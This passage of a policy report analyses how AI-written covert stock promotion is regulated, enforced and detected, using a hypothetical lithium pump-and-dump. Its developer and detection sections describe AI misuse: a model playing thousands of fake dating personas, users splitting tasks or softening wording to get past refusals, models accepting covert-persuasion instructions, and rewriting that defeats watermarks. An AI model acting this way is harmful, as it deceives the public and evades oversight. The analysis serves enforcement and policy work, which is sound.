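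It is unclear whether the lithium articles inform the public on a matter of public interest. News about a listed company could qualify, and to dispute this the marketer would have to argue that the articles weren't meant to inform anyone. The exception for reviewed text would be easier to use. The marketer's budget already includes £1 an article for a quick human check, and that may be enough to remove the duty if a registered company takes editorial responsibility for the website. The invented reporter in the byline can't take that responsibility, but the company behind it can. The reach of the exception depends on how thorough the review must be. If proofreading is enough, it will cover many publishers besides newspapers.

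The exception fits the rule's purpose, since newspaper readers can complain to an editor whatever software the reporter used. But it does not protect readers from a hidden sponsor, because the person who takes responsibility for the text may be the one who wants to sell the shares. Article 50 leaves other transparency duties in place, so the marketer must still disclose the shareholding under the Market Abuse Regulation.

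Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving developers until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marking to the output of systems already on the market. Parliament and Council negotiators agreed in May 2026 on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026. The extension covers only this marking, so deployers' duties kept the August date. Readers see the marking only if a platform or browser looks for it and shows them the result.

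### Britain and New York

Britain has no general duty to label AI content. The Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's own regulator, applies the same codes however an advertisement was made, and considers whether failing to disclose the use of AI would mislead people. Its codes do require that advertising be recognisable as advertising. British readers of the lithium articles therefore have rules about disclosing commercial interests but none specifically about disclosing AI use. For covert promotion, rules about commercial interests are more useful, provided that somebody enforces them.

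A narrow New York law requires anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term covers a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

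A video advertisement in which an invented saver describes a good trade would clearly fall under the New York law. It is less clear whether the EU Act would treat it as a deepfake, because the Act's definition requires the content to resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and the saver resembles nobody in particular. A fake video of a famous investor would clearly be a deepfake under the EU Act, but it would fall outside New York's definition because viewers can identify the person.

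New York's law does not cover written articles, so all 400 lithium pieces could appear there without an AI label. A promoter who made a video could comply by adding a line saying that the saver is computer-generated. Viewers would then learn that the saver had never bought the shares, but not that the promoter had two million of them to sell.

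## Enforcement against finfluencers and paid promoters

Whether these rules deter the lithium marketer depends on how often regulators catch promoters and what promoters lose when caught. Since the SEC's 2017 cases over paid articles, regulators have mostly pursued finfluencers, who are easier to find than the owner of an anonymous website because they use their own names and show their faces.

### Reality stars and a trading scheme

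In May 2024 the FCA charged nine people over an unauthorised foreign-exchange trading scheme that reality television stars had promoted on Instagram. According to Fortune (2024), the FCA alleged that two of the nine, Emmanuel Nwanze and Holly Thompson, ran an Instagram account that gave advice on contracts for difference without authorisation, and that Nwanze paid the stars to promote the investments. Contracts for difference let traders bet on changes in a price, here a currency's, without owning the currency. Traders often borrow to enlarge their bets, so they can lose more than they put in. The FCA says 80% of customers lose money.

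The FCA's *'Finfluencers’ Charged For Promoting Unauthorised Trading Scheme* (2024) lists one count of issuing unauthorised promotions against Thompson and each of the seven stars. Most of the defendants pleaded not guilty in July 2024, and the court set trials for 1 February and 15 March 2027, the earliest dates available according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *'Finfluencer' trial dates set* (2024). The FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* reports that all seven stars later pleaded guilty and were sentenced in early 2026.

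| Defendant | Sentence | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lauren Goodger | £3,750 fine | £5,778 |
| Yazmin Oukhellou | £974 fine | £1,000 |
| Scott Timlin | £938 fine | £1,000 |
| Jamie Clayton | £820 fine | £1,000 |
| Biggs Chris | £600 fine | £1,000 |
| Rebecca Gormley | Conditional discharge | £2,866 |
| Eva Zapico | Absolute discharge | £1,770 |

A conditional discharge means no punishment unless the person offends again within a set time, and an absolute discharge means no punishment at all. The fines total £7,082 and the costs about £14,400. The promoters' accounts had 4.5 million followers between them.

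Goodger is the one defendant whose fee and penalty are both public. LBC, a British radio station, reported that she received £2,275 for four posts in 2020 and 2021 promoting a trading tips account she knew little about. Her fine and costs came to £9,528, so someone in her position would have lost money on average only if the chance of conviction was above 24% (2,275 ÷ 9,528). That leaves out legal fees and lost television work, which could easily be worth more than the fine, though an invented author would have no television work to lose.

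Lewis Silkin, a law firm, called the sentences a missed opportunity and argued that the fines were a fraction of what the influencers had earned from the posts. That isn't true of Goodger, whose fine alone was more than her reported fee, but it may be true of some of the others, since a £600 fine is about what she got for a single post. As Lewis Silkin also points out, the Advertising Standards Authority had already ruled against Goodger before she made the posts, and that ruling did not deter her.

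Nwanze and Thompson are not among the seven. Nwanze pleaded not guilty in 2024, and one person in the case was still awaiting trial in August 2026. More than five years after some of the posts appeared, the court has punished only the people who publicly promoted the scheme, and who organised it remains unresolved.

### Later British cases

Guilty pleas have shortened some newer cases. Aaron Chalmers, another reality star, had more than two million Instagram followers. He admitted illegally promoting a foreign-exchange scheme in April 2026. *Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him in November with Jason Agbodza, a finfluencer. *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Chalmers was fined £3,072 plus £2,836 in costs and surcharge, and Agbodza £1,173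 plus £2,114, though no official announcement has confirmed these amounts.

Contested cases are much slower. The FCA's *Trial date set for individual charged with illegal promotions* (2026) reports a trial date of 12 June 2028 for a defendant who pleaded not guilty on 30 July 2026. Three men whom the FCA charged after an operation in June 2025 also pleaded not guilty and had a Crown Court hearing that October (FCA, 2025).

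All of these are section 21 cases, so the prosecutor did not have to show that anybody had hidden a payment. They therefore give little indication of how a court would treat a hidden interest.

### Kim Kardashian and EthereumMax

The best-known case about a hidden payment is the American one against Kim Kardashian, who had over 200 million Instagram followers. EthereumMax, the business behind the crypto token EMAX, paid her $250,000 to post about it in June 2021. The post carried the hashtag "#ad", so followers could tell that it was an advertisement, but it did not state the amount. The SEC treated EMAX as a security, and section 17(b) requires promoters of securities to disclose how much they were paid.

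In October 2022 Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million (a $1 million penalty plus her fee with interest) and not to promote crypto securities for three years. She neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC did not have to show that the post was false or that anyone had lost money, which helps explain why the case settled only 16 months after the post.

Kardashian paid about five times her fee, so the break-even chance of getting caught was about 20%, close to Goodger's 24%. The real chance is surely much lower for most promoters, since undisclosed sponsorship is common and cases like hers are rare enough to make international news.

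The SEC brought a second case over the same token in February 2023, against the former basketball player Paul Pierce, who agreed to pay about $1.4 million. Pierce had promoted EMAX without disclosing that he was given more than $244,000 worth of the tokens to do so. His posts were also misleading, because one showed an account with large holdings and profits when his own holdings were much smaller.

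Neither case would help much against the lithium marketer, because EthereumMax issued the token and the marketer is only a shareholder. The SEC would also find it harder to bring the same case over a typical memecoin now that its staff do not regard such tokens as securities.

### Atlas Trading

In December 2022, American prosecutors charged eight traders connected with Atlas Trading, an online chat community for share traders, with fraud. The men, most of them popular on Twitter, allegedly made about $114 million between January 2020 and April 2022 by buying shares, encouraging their followers to buy them too, and then selling without saying so, sometimes while telling followers that they were still holding. If the allegations are true, nobody had to pay the men to post because they profited from the rise in price, as the lithium marketer does.

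In March 2024 the trial judge dismissed the indictment. Federal fraud law protects money and property, and the judge held that the indictment described followers who had lost only accurate information. A federal appeals court later reversed the dismissal and reinstated the charges. The appeal concerned whether the alleged facts would amount to fraud and did not settle whether the men did what the prosecutors say.

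That dispute matters for covert promotion because the marketer's readers also get what they ordered, real shares in a real company at the market price. Under the trial judge's reasoning, a prosecutor would have struggled to say what the marketer had taken from them. Now that the appeals court has reinstated the charges, the defence that nothing was taken is weaker, at least in the states the court covers.

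Courts are much harsher when the promoter steals investors' money. Kelly (2026), in *Ex-indy rep turned phony finfluencer gets two years in prison*, reported on Kenneth Thom, a former broker who became a finfluencer called "K Money" and defrauded investors of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thom's two-year sentence is the most that a British court could have given any of the seven reality stars, none of whom received prison time.

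### India and South Africa

An Indian case resembles the lithium scheme more closely than the British cases do. In July 2022 two YouTube channels ran videos praising a small broadcasting company, Sadhna Broadcast, and falsely claiming, among other things, that the Adani conglomerate would take it over. The number of small shareholders rose from about 2,000 to about 55,000, and people connected with the scheme sold shares to them.

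India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), barred the main suspects from the market in March 2023, while it was still investigating. Its final order in May 2025 banned 59 people and firms for between one and five years and told them to hand over about 580 million rupees (roughly £5 million), plus interest. It also fined each of them between 500,000 and 50 million rupees.

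Unlike in the British criminal cases, SEBI barred the suspects from trading, about eight months after the videos, and pursued the profits of everyone who had sold, including those who had not appeared in a video. An order to hand over the gain reduces the marketer's expected profit far more than a fine of a few thousand pounds, because the amount grows with the success of the promotion. At the 8% rise used earlier, the lithium marketer gains £80,000 on the shares. An order for that amount would leave them with a loss of £40,400, which is what they spent on the campaign.

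Gerhard van Deventer, head of enforcement at South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority, told journalists in August 2026 that it had also penalised several finfluencers for giving financial advice without a licence (Malinga, 2026, *Unlicensed SA finfluencers face enforcement action*). He gave no names or amounts, so it is hard to judge whether the fines were large enough to matter. The authority also wants to contact finfluencers to explain the law before they break it, and van Deventer said that some of them do useful work by repeating its warnings about scams.

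### What a case costs

Enforcement is expensive compared with what the courts collect. Professional Adviser's *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000* (2026) gives the result of a freedom-of-information request by its sister title, Investment Week. Between 1 July 2023 and 10 July 2026, the FCA spent almost £250,000 on two operations against finfluencers, one of them the case against the reality stars. The costs the court ordered the seven to pay would cover less than 6% of that.

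The £250,000 works out at about £36,000 for each of the seven convictions. Some of the money went on the other operation, so the true figure may be closer to half that, or £18,000. The FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or possibly fraudulent firms and people in 2025. At £18,000 each, prosecuting one defendant per warning would cost about £42 million, and the courts would need room for the extra cases. This estimate is probably low, because the seven pleaded guilty and the FCA didn't have to pay for a trial.

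The FCA therefore relies mostly on warnings and requests to remove accounts. It has led two international weeks of action against finfluencers and published figures for Britain's part in them (FCA, 2025; FCA, 2026).

| | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part worldwide | 9 | 17 |
| Criminal proceedings in Britain | 3 people | 2 people, plus Chalmers's guilty plea |
| Warning letters | 7 | 4 |
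| New warning alerts | 50 | 34 |
| Takedown requests to social media platforms | over 650 | 120 |

The fall in takedown requests may not mean much, because the 2026 figure counts accounts and the FCA does not say that the 2025 figure does. In 2026 the FCA also counted the advertisements in the accounts on Meta's platforms. Its week-long search found 1,267 illegal ones, which had reached at least 2.3 million British accounts, while a handful of people faced court.

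Two-thirds of those advertisements came from firms or people already on the FCA's Warning List. A warning helps savers who check the list before investing, but it evidently doesn't stop the firm from advertising. Warnings are even less useful against covert promotion. The lithium articles don't name a promoter for readers to look up, and the mining company they feature is a genuine business that has no reason to be on the list.

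### Promoters in another country

IOSCO surveyed its members, the national securities regulators, for its 2025 report on finfluencers. According to the report, regulators use cease-and-desist orders, financial penalties and public warnings, and also educate investors and finfluencers. IOSCO found that many finfluencers do not know the financial rules, and that some work outside them because local law doesn't cover what they do. It encourages regulators to close such gaps and to use data analytics and social media surveillance to find offenders.

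Borders limit the three measures to different degrees. A regulator can publish a warning about someone in any country. It can also order a foreigner to stop or to pay, but collecting the money is harder if the person has no assets within its reach. IOSCO says the global reach of social media complicates both oversight and enforcement.

Enforcement is hard partly because the same post can be illegal in one country and lawful in another. If the lithium marketer lives in the United States and aims the articles at British savers, that is a crime under section 21, but an American regulator would have to prove fraud or find a payment that section 17(b) covers. The FCA could prosecute only if it could bring the marketer to a British court, and extradition seems very unlikely for an offence that usually ends in a fine of about £1,000.

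Under a 2002 IOSCO agreement, regulators can ask one another for bank and brokerage records, which the FCA would need to connect a foreign marketer with the shares. The agreement doesn't oblige a regulator to prosecute on another's behalf.

The weeks of action are a looser kind of cooperation, in which regulators act at the same time but mainly in their own countries. Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates joined both. No American regulator appears on either list, although the United States has the world's largest share market and is home to most of the big social networks. The FCA had 16 partners in April 2026, which still left promoters many places to work from.

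### When a model writes the promotion

Almost every case above began with someone followers could name. The FCA could invite finfluencers to interviews and send them letters, and the seven who pleaded guilty knew who had paid them. The lithium articles have invented bylines, so there is no author to question. If the marketer runs an open model on their own computer, the model's developer has no record of the requests either.

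Removals also do less damage to the marketer. A finfluencer who loses an account with two million followers loses years of work and most of their income, while the marketer loses an article that cost £1. If platforms and websites deleted all 400 articles every week and the marketer replaced them nine times, the extra 3,600 articles would cost £3,600. That would raise the break-even point from 2.02p a share to 2.2p, too small an increase to deter the marketer much.

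The marketer's distribution budget is more exposed. Replacing a website that search engines trust is slow and expensive, and so is replacing an advertising account with a history of paid bills. If a takedown forced the marketer to spend the whole £40,000 distribution budget again, the break-even point would double to about 4p. Regulators who want to hurt this kind of campaign should therefore focus on the sites and advertising accounts rather than individual articles.

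Payment and trading records are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the promotion. Somebody paid the websites and the advertising system. In a commission scheme, the sign-up link contains a code identifying whom the trading platform should pay, so the platform must have the promoter's payment details. In a pump and dump, somebody has to sell the shares. British and EU investment firms report their trades to regulators with a code for each client, and someone selling two million shares in a company with a normal trading volume of 100,000 a day would stand out in those reports.

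The marketer could hide by splitting the shares among 20 accounts in other people's names, with each account selling 5,000 shares a day for four weeks. But that requires 20 people who will lend their names and keep quiet, so the marketer loses much of the secrecy gained by not hiring writers. SEBI's order, which covers 59 people and firms, suggests how large such a group can get and how a regulator can use trading records to uncover it.

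These traces are weaker in some settings. Owners of crypto tokens can sell from anonymous wallets, and a regulator may learn who they are only when they convert the proceeds into ordinary money at an exchange that checks identity. When a chatbot follows a sponsor's instruction, each user gets a different answer, so there may be no post to take down, and the evidence is in the system prompt and the contract between the sponsor and the deployer. The small schemes that cheap text makes worthwhile are the hardest to reach, because a regulator that spends £18,000 or more on a conviction will rarely pursue someone who made £2,000.

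No regulator has yet punished anyone, in a prominent case, for a covert investment promotion that a language model wrote. None of the cases above depended on machine-written text, and the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, was about fake product reviews. But it is too early to conclude much from this, because such cases take years. Goodger's posts from 2020 and 2021 led to a sentence in 2026. At that pace, a British criminal case over articles from ChatGPT's first year would end in about 2028.

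Such a case might already exist without anyone noticing that AI was used, since prosecutors would have no reason to mention in a section 21 charge sheet how the promoter produced the articles.

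## What developers and platforms can detect and block

Regulators usually act years after a promotion has run. Model developers and platforms could act sooner, because developers receive the requests to write the articles and platforms can watch the articles spread, but neither can see the marketer's brokerage account.

### What developers prohibit

Anthropic has the most specific rules of the three largest American developers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect on 12 November and covers both commercial and political activity. Under the *Usage Policy*, users may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. They may not invent people or news outlets to mislead readers about a text's origin, or spread it through websites that only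 look independent. The policy also prohibits planting such material for search engines and AI systems to draw on.

The lithium marketer's invented bylines would break these rules. The sponsorship rule may not apply, because it is unclear whether a saver choosing a share is a "decision-maker".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and do not mention hidden sponsorship. Jaidka and Ahmed describe an earlier version that restricted "false online engagement", a phrase missing from the current one. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is similarly general but bans misleading claims of financial expertise.

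| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsorship | Banned by name in content meant to influence opinion or decision-makers | Only the general ban on deceit | Only the general ban on deceptive actions |
| Fake people and engagement | Fake personas, accounts, outlets and reviews banned | Impersonation and spam banned | Deceptive impersonation and spam banned |
| Investment advice | Personalised recommendations need review by a qualified person, and the client must know that AI was used | Tools giving tailored advice that needs a licence must involve a licensed professional | No rule on advice as such |

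The advice rules barely apply to the lithium articles, because these give every reader the same tip. Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* that Anthropic's update also removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses.

OpenAI used to control this kind of writing more tightly. According to its policy changelog, in early 2021 it did not allow customers to build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and it required businesses to register their applications. It dropped the registration requirement on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and said it would monitor for violations instead.

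### What a request reveals

Monitoring works badly here because a covert promoter's request looks the same as one from an investor relations department, a newsletter writer or a student. A missing "sponsored" label is no sign of wrongdoing either, since an honest publisher would normally add it on its own page after the model had finished.

If one in a thousand requests for an article about a share came from a covert promoter, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users to stop one promoter, who could then try another model. A model could ask whether the user has a stake in any of the companies, or put a blank disclosure line at the top of every such article. That would help careless users, but a covert promoter would lie or delete the line.

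Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a large scale. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-playing product, and "the monetization and deception were not visible from inside any exchange". The model stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled.

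Models do refuse some requests whose purpose is obvious. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A firm building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia got past some refusals by proposing milder wording, which the lithium marketer would not need to do.

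Measured refusal rates for commercial deception are low. In Ren and colleagues' simulated fraud ring, most models refused no more than 0.3% of the time, and the five models in the eBook experiment accepted an instruction to persuade people without letting them notice. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained harmful content from all 23 leading models they tested, in every category, including one covering financial scams and market manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused to recommend payday lenders, which shows that a model can refuse when the product itself has a bad reputation. None of these tests measured how often models refuse to write a truthful article for a hidden sponsor, and a high rate would mostly show that they were refusing ordinary work.

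### Accounts that developers have banned

A developer can learn more from an account's whole history than from one request. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia and Nigeria, that posed as investment firms and lured people into depositing money on fake trading platforms. One network had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then social media messages in their voices.

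Another scam invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts chatted about investing. One played the expert and the others played investors of varying confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single request, so anyone who read it could see that one author had written every part.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company also banned a Cambodian network that used dating profiles to lead people into fake cryptocurrency and gold investments. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests how much a developer depends on companies that see the later stages of a scam. The network may have reached hundreds of targets, but how much money it took is unknown.

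These bans probably cover a small share of investment fraud. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers used ChatGPT more than 600,000 times a month. This is only a rough order of magnitude because OpenAI does not explain how it counts a use, but a few published cases with hundreds of targets cannot account for much of it.

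Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That total does not measure bans for covert financial promotion, because it includes violations of any kind, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

The share is likely to be even smaller for covert promotion. In the OpenAI cases above, the investments were fake and the requests often made that clear. The case closest to the lithium campaign is political. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. It took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic traced the sites to one operator through their shared hosting and banned the account.

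Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the agency's sites had found a real audience. By then, LKM had published 22 times as many articles as the 400 the lithium marketer plans. The smaller campaign would leave much less activity to detect, particularly if the marketer spread it over several accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Split across that many accounts, the lithium campaign would come to about 14 articles per account.

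Promoters can also split the work between models from different companies. The 2025 and 2026 editions of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* both report that banned users increasingly appeared to be using several models. A marketer might plan the campaign with one company's model and write the articles with another's, so each developer would hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic also says it loses sight of an influence operation when the content goes live.

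### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer may attach a licence that forbids fraud, but it does not see users' requests and has no accounts to close. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less.

Anthropic ran into this limit in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Because the finished system ran on local models, banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but did not shut down the system.

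Open models have usually lagged behind the best commercial ones, but a marketer who needs 400 readable articles doesn't need the strongest model. Many people, however, use open models through a hosting company, which could keep records and ban customers as a developer does. Only a marketer who runs the model privately avoids both the records and the bans.

### Detecting machine-written text

Software can examine an article without knowing who requested it, but early detectors of machine-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it that July. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

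The best commercial detectors have since improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several in 2025. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse, even when a "humaniser" program had rewritten the machine text to disguise it. An open-source detector did far worse, so a small publisher using free software may still get error rates like those of older detectors. New models and new disguises could also make the best detectors less accurate.

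Hidden markers, or watermarks, take a different approach. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several plausible ones. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into two groups at each step, and the model leans towards one of them, called green. If each group is half the vocabulary, ordinary text of T tokens contains about T/2 green ones by chance. The detector counts the green tokens, G, and calculates

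z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Suppose a lithium article has 1,000 tokens and the model picks green ones 60% of the time. Then G is 600 and z is 6.3, a score that fewer than one ordinary article in a billion would reach.

Light editing weakens this signal but does not remove it. The scheme re-sorts the vocabulary according to the preceding token, so changing one token affects both that token and the next. If the marketer's checker changes a fifth of the tokens, G falls to about 560 and z to 3.8, a score that about one in 13,000 ordinary articles would reach by chance. If another model rewrites the whole article and leaves only 520 green tokens, z falls to 1.3, and about a tenth of human-written articles would score at least as high.

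Google uses a related method, SynthID, to mark text from its Gemini models. In a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked text as highly as unmarked text. Google says detection becomes much less reliable after thorough rewriting or translation. A checker also needs the detection tool from the developer whose model wrote the text, and an open model need not add a marker. The EU's duty to mark machine-written text will make markers more common among commercial models, but a careful marketer can avoid those models.

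Even a very good detector of machine-written text is poorly suited to finding covert promotion. Suppose a financial website receives 1,000 articles in a month. People wrote 700 of them, models wrote 300, and ten of the 300 are covert promotions. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 292 articles, only nine or ten of them covert promotions. An editor who rejected all 292 would turn away about 30 other articles for each promotion stopped, and would still publish almost any promotion written by a freelancer.

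### Checks on advertisers and accounts

Platforms can check who is paying for an advertisement. Since September 2021, Google has required firms that advertise financial services to British users to show that the FCA has authorised them or that they qualify for an exemption. Meta later adopted a similar requirement. These checks matter because fraudsters also use paid advertisements. In one romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement.

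Platform checks miss some illegal advertisements. Checking advertisers' names against the FCA's Warning List might have stopped about 850 of the illegal advertisements that the FCA found on Meta's platforms in April 2026, unless the advertisers were using other names. The count doesn't show how many more there would have been without any checks.

Scammers also prepare for platforms' reviews. The operators of an investment scam that OpenAI traced to Nigeria asked ChatGPT to check draft advertisements against a platform's published terms. The dating-app studio built screens that appeared only during Apple's or Google's review.

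A platform might never ask the lithium marketer for financial authorisation. It asks only after recognising an advertisement as financial, and one that links to "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching" promotes a news article. Unpaid posts and articles on other people's websites do not go through the advertising system.

For unpaid posts, platforms look for accounts that behave alike. LKM made this easy by creating many of its more than 250 commenting accounts in June and July 2025 and, in September, publishing almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda on its sites within three minutes of one another. Removing suspicious accounts also worked well in Ren and colleagues' simulation, but those accounts were all openly pursuing fraud.

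More careful operators leave fewer patterns. The University of Zurich's covert accounts on Reddit posted after random delays, and Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so two of the accounts rarely commented in the same discussion. The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, which a promoter would not have done. But selling shares requires many accounts to mention the same small company, and platforms can look for that pattern. The Zurich accounts did not create it because they argued about many subjects, from Costco chickens to public transport.

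Genuine enthusiasm for a share can also produce this pattern. In a rising market, thousands of unconnected people may praise one mining company within a day, and a platform that removed all their posts would silence honest investors. Account creation dates, shared devices and payment details distinguish covert promotion from genuine enthusiasm better than the posts themselves do.

YouTube adds its commission label automatically, but creators have to turn on the paid-partnership tags on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, so a covert promoter can leave them off.

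Search engines have more power over articles, since they can push a whole website down the results. Google's penalties for parasite SEO work this way and require no proof of who paid for a page. However, an operator with as many sites as Clickout can keep using its other sites.

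## Who should carry the legal duties

Several people and firms handle a covert promotion before a reader sees it, and the law could require any of them to stop it. A legal duty works best when it falls on someone who knows about the hidden interest, can stop the promotion cheaply, and can be taken to court.

| Party | Knows about the payment or holding | Power to prevent | Cost of preventing | Within reach of a court |
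|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Always | Complete | Only the lost profit | Often hidden or abroad |
| Deployer of a chatbot that earns commission | Yes | Complete, by changing the system prompt | Only the lost commission | Usually, as a registered business |
| Publisher | Only if it charged for the article or asked | Can refuse or label the article | A few questions per article | Varies, since some networks hide their owners |
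| Platform | Knows who bought advertising, but not who owns shares | Can cut off most readers | Checks on every advertiser and many accounts | The largest ones, yes |
| Developer | Rarely | Can refuse or ban, but the user can switch models | Refusing or investigating many honest users | The largest ones, yes |

In the lithium case, the marketer knows about the two million shares but is the hardest party to find, because they can hide behind an invented byline. A British court could easily reach OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their London offices, but those companies know nothing about the shares. When a chatbot is paid by commission, its deployer knows about the payment, can remove the instruction in a minute and usually has a registered address.

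Lawyers call a firm a gatekeeper if the law punishes it for failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in 1986 that such liability makes sense where ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeeper can stop them reliably and at reasonable cost, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. Auditors fit this description fairly well, since a company can't list its shares without audited accounts. Model developers fit it less well, because if one turned the lithium marketer away, the marketer would just go to another developer or download a model.

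### Whether a developer communicates the promotion

Under section 21, communicating a promotion includes causing somebody else to communicate it, so a developer might be liable in either way.

When the marketer asks a commercial model for an article, the developer's system sends text to the marketer. Nobody would see that as an attempt to persuade the marketer, who ordered the text and already owns the shares. Readers see the article on a website after the marketer has accepted it and chosen where to publish it. The FCA's guidance excludes people who only produce material for others to use as advertisements. A developer seems to have at least as strong a claim to that exclusion as a freelance copywriter, who, unlike the developer, would normally read the brief.

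Whether the developer causes the publication depends on the meaning of "cause", which varies between English cases. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin had not caused the death of the adult who chose to inject it. In *Empress Car Company* (1998), a river pollution case, the same court held that a company could cause a leak even if a stranger had opened the tap, unless the stranger's act was extraordinary. If a court read section 21 like the pollution statute, it could hold a developer responsible for any promotion the developer should have expected. But that reading would also cover the copywriters whom the FCA leaves out, so a court probably wouldn't adopt it.

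Developers can't claim the exemption for mere conduits, because a model composes the text instead of passing on someone else's. In the lithium case the developer probably doesn't communicate the promotion, so it wouldn't need the exemption.

A developer might carry legal duties when it also runs the chatbot. If a saver asks ChatGPT which lithium miner to buy, OpenAI sends the answer straight to the saver, with no marketer in between. The issue is then whether a reasonable observer would think OpenAI meant to persuade the saver to invest. A developer has a good argument that it had no such intention if it earns the same subscription whichever share the saver buys, but a much weaker one if it earns a commission on the purchase.

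The US Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main part of Rule 10b-5. The Court compared others who help prepare the statement to speechwriters. Under that test, the marketer, not the developer, makes the statements in the lithium articles. The SEC can also pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a securities fraud, but private investors cannot.

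English criminal law also punishes people who knowingly help someone commit an offence. In 1958 a court convicted the National Coal Board of aiding an offence because its weighbridge operator let a lorry leave although he knew it was overloaded. A developer might be in a similar position if it investigated an account, found that it was running illegal promotions and kept serving it.

### Leaving the duties with sponsors and deployers

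The FCA holds that existing duties are enough for now. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said in October that it would not press for new legislation on AI despite the risks. Three days earlier, in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, had asked AI providers to voluntarily explain the limits of the financial information their models give. She called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*. The FCA set no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

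The case for this position is that the law already covers the people who know about the hidden interest. Section 21, the rules on market abuse and the law of fraud all apply to the lithium marketer, whether a person or a language model wrote the articles. Regulated firms also remain responsible for AI services that they buy from others, so a broker can't blame its chatbot's supplier. However, the trade body TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members wanted clarity about how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved.

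The best reply is that a duty deters only people who expect to get caught. At the 8% price rise used earlier, the marketer makes £39,600. With a 1% chance of conviction, the penalty would have to be nearly £4 million to cancel that profit on average. The largest fine given to any of the seven reality stars was £3,750, which at the same 1% chance would add £37.50 to the campaign's expected cost.

Readers also have trouble getting their money back. Section 30 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets someone who bought an investment because of an illegal promotion escape the contract and recover what they paid. That helps a buyer who dealt directly with the promoter. But a reader who bought the lithium shares on a stock exchange doesn't know who sold them, and a court may enforce the contract for a seller who knew nothing about the promotion.

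Disclaimers would do little about covert promotion, because they don't tell the saver whether anyone paid for the recommendation. Rusu's request also covers only what chatbots tell their users, so it doesn't affect articles that a marketer commissions and publishes elsewhere.

### Bringing chatbots inside the perimeter

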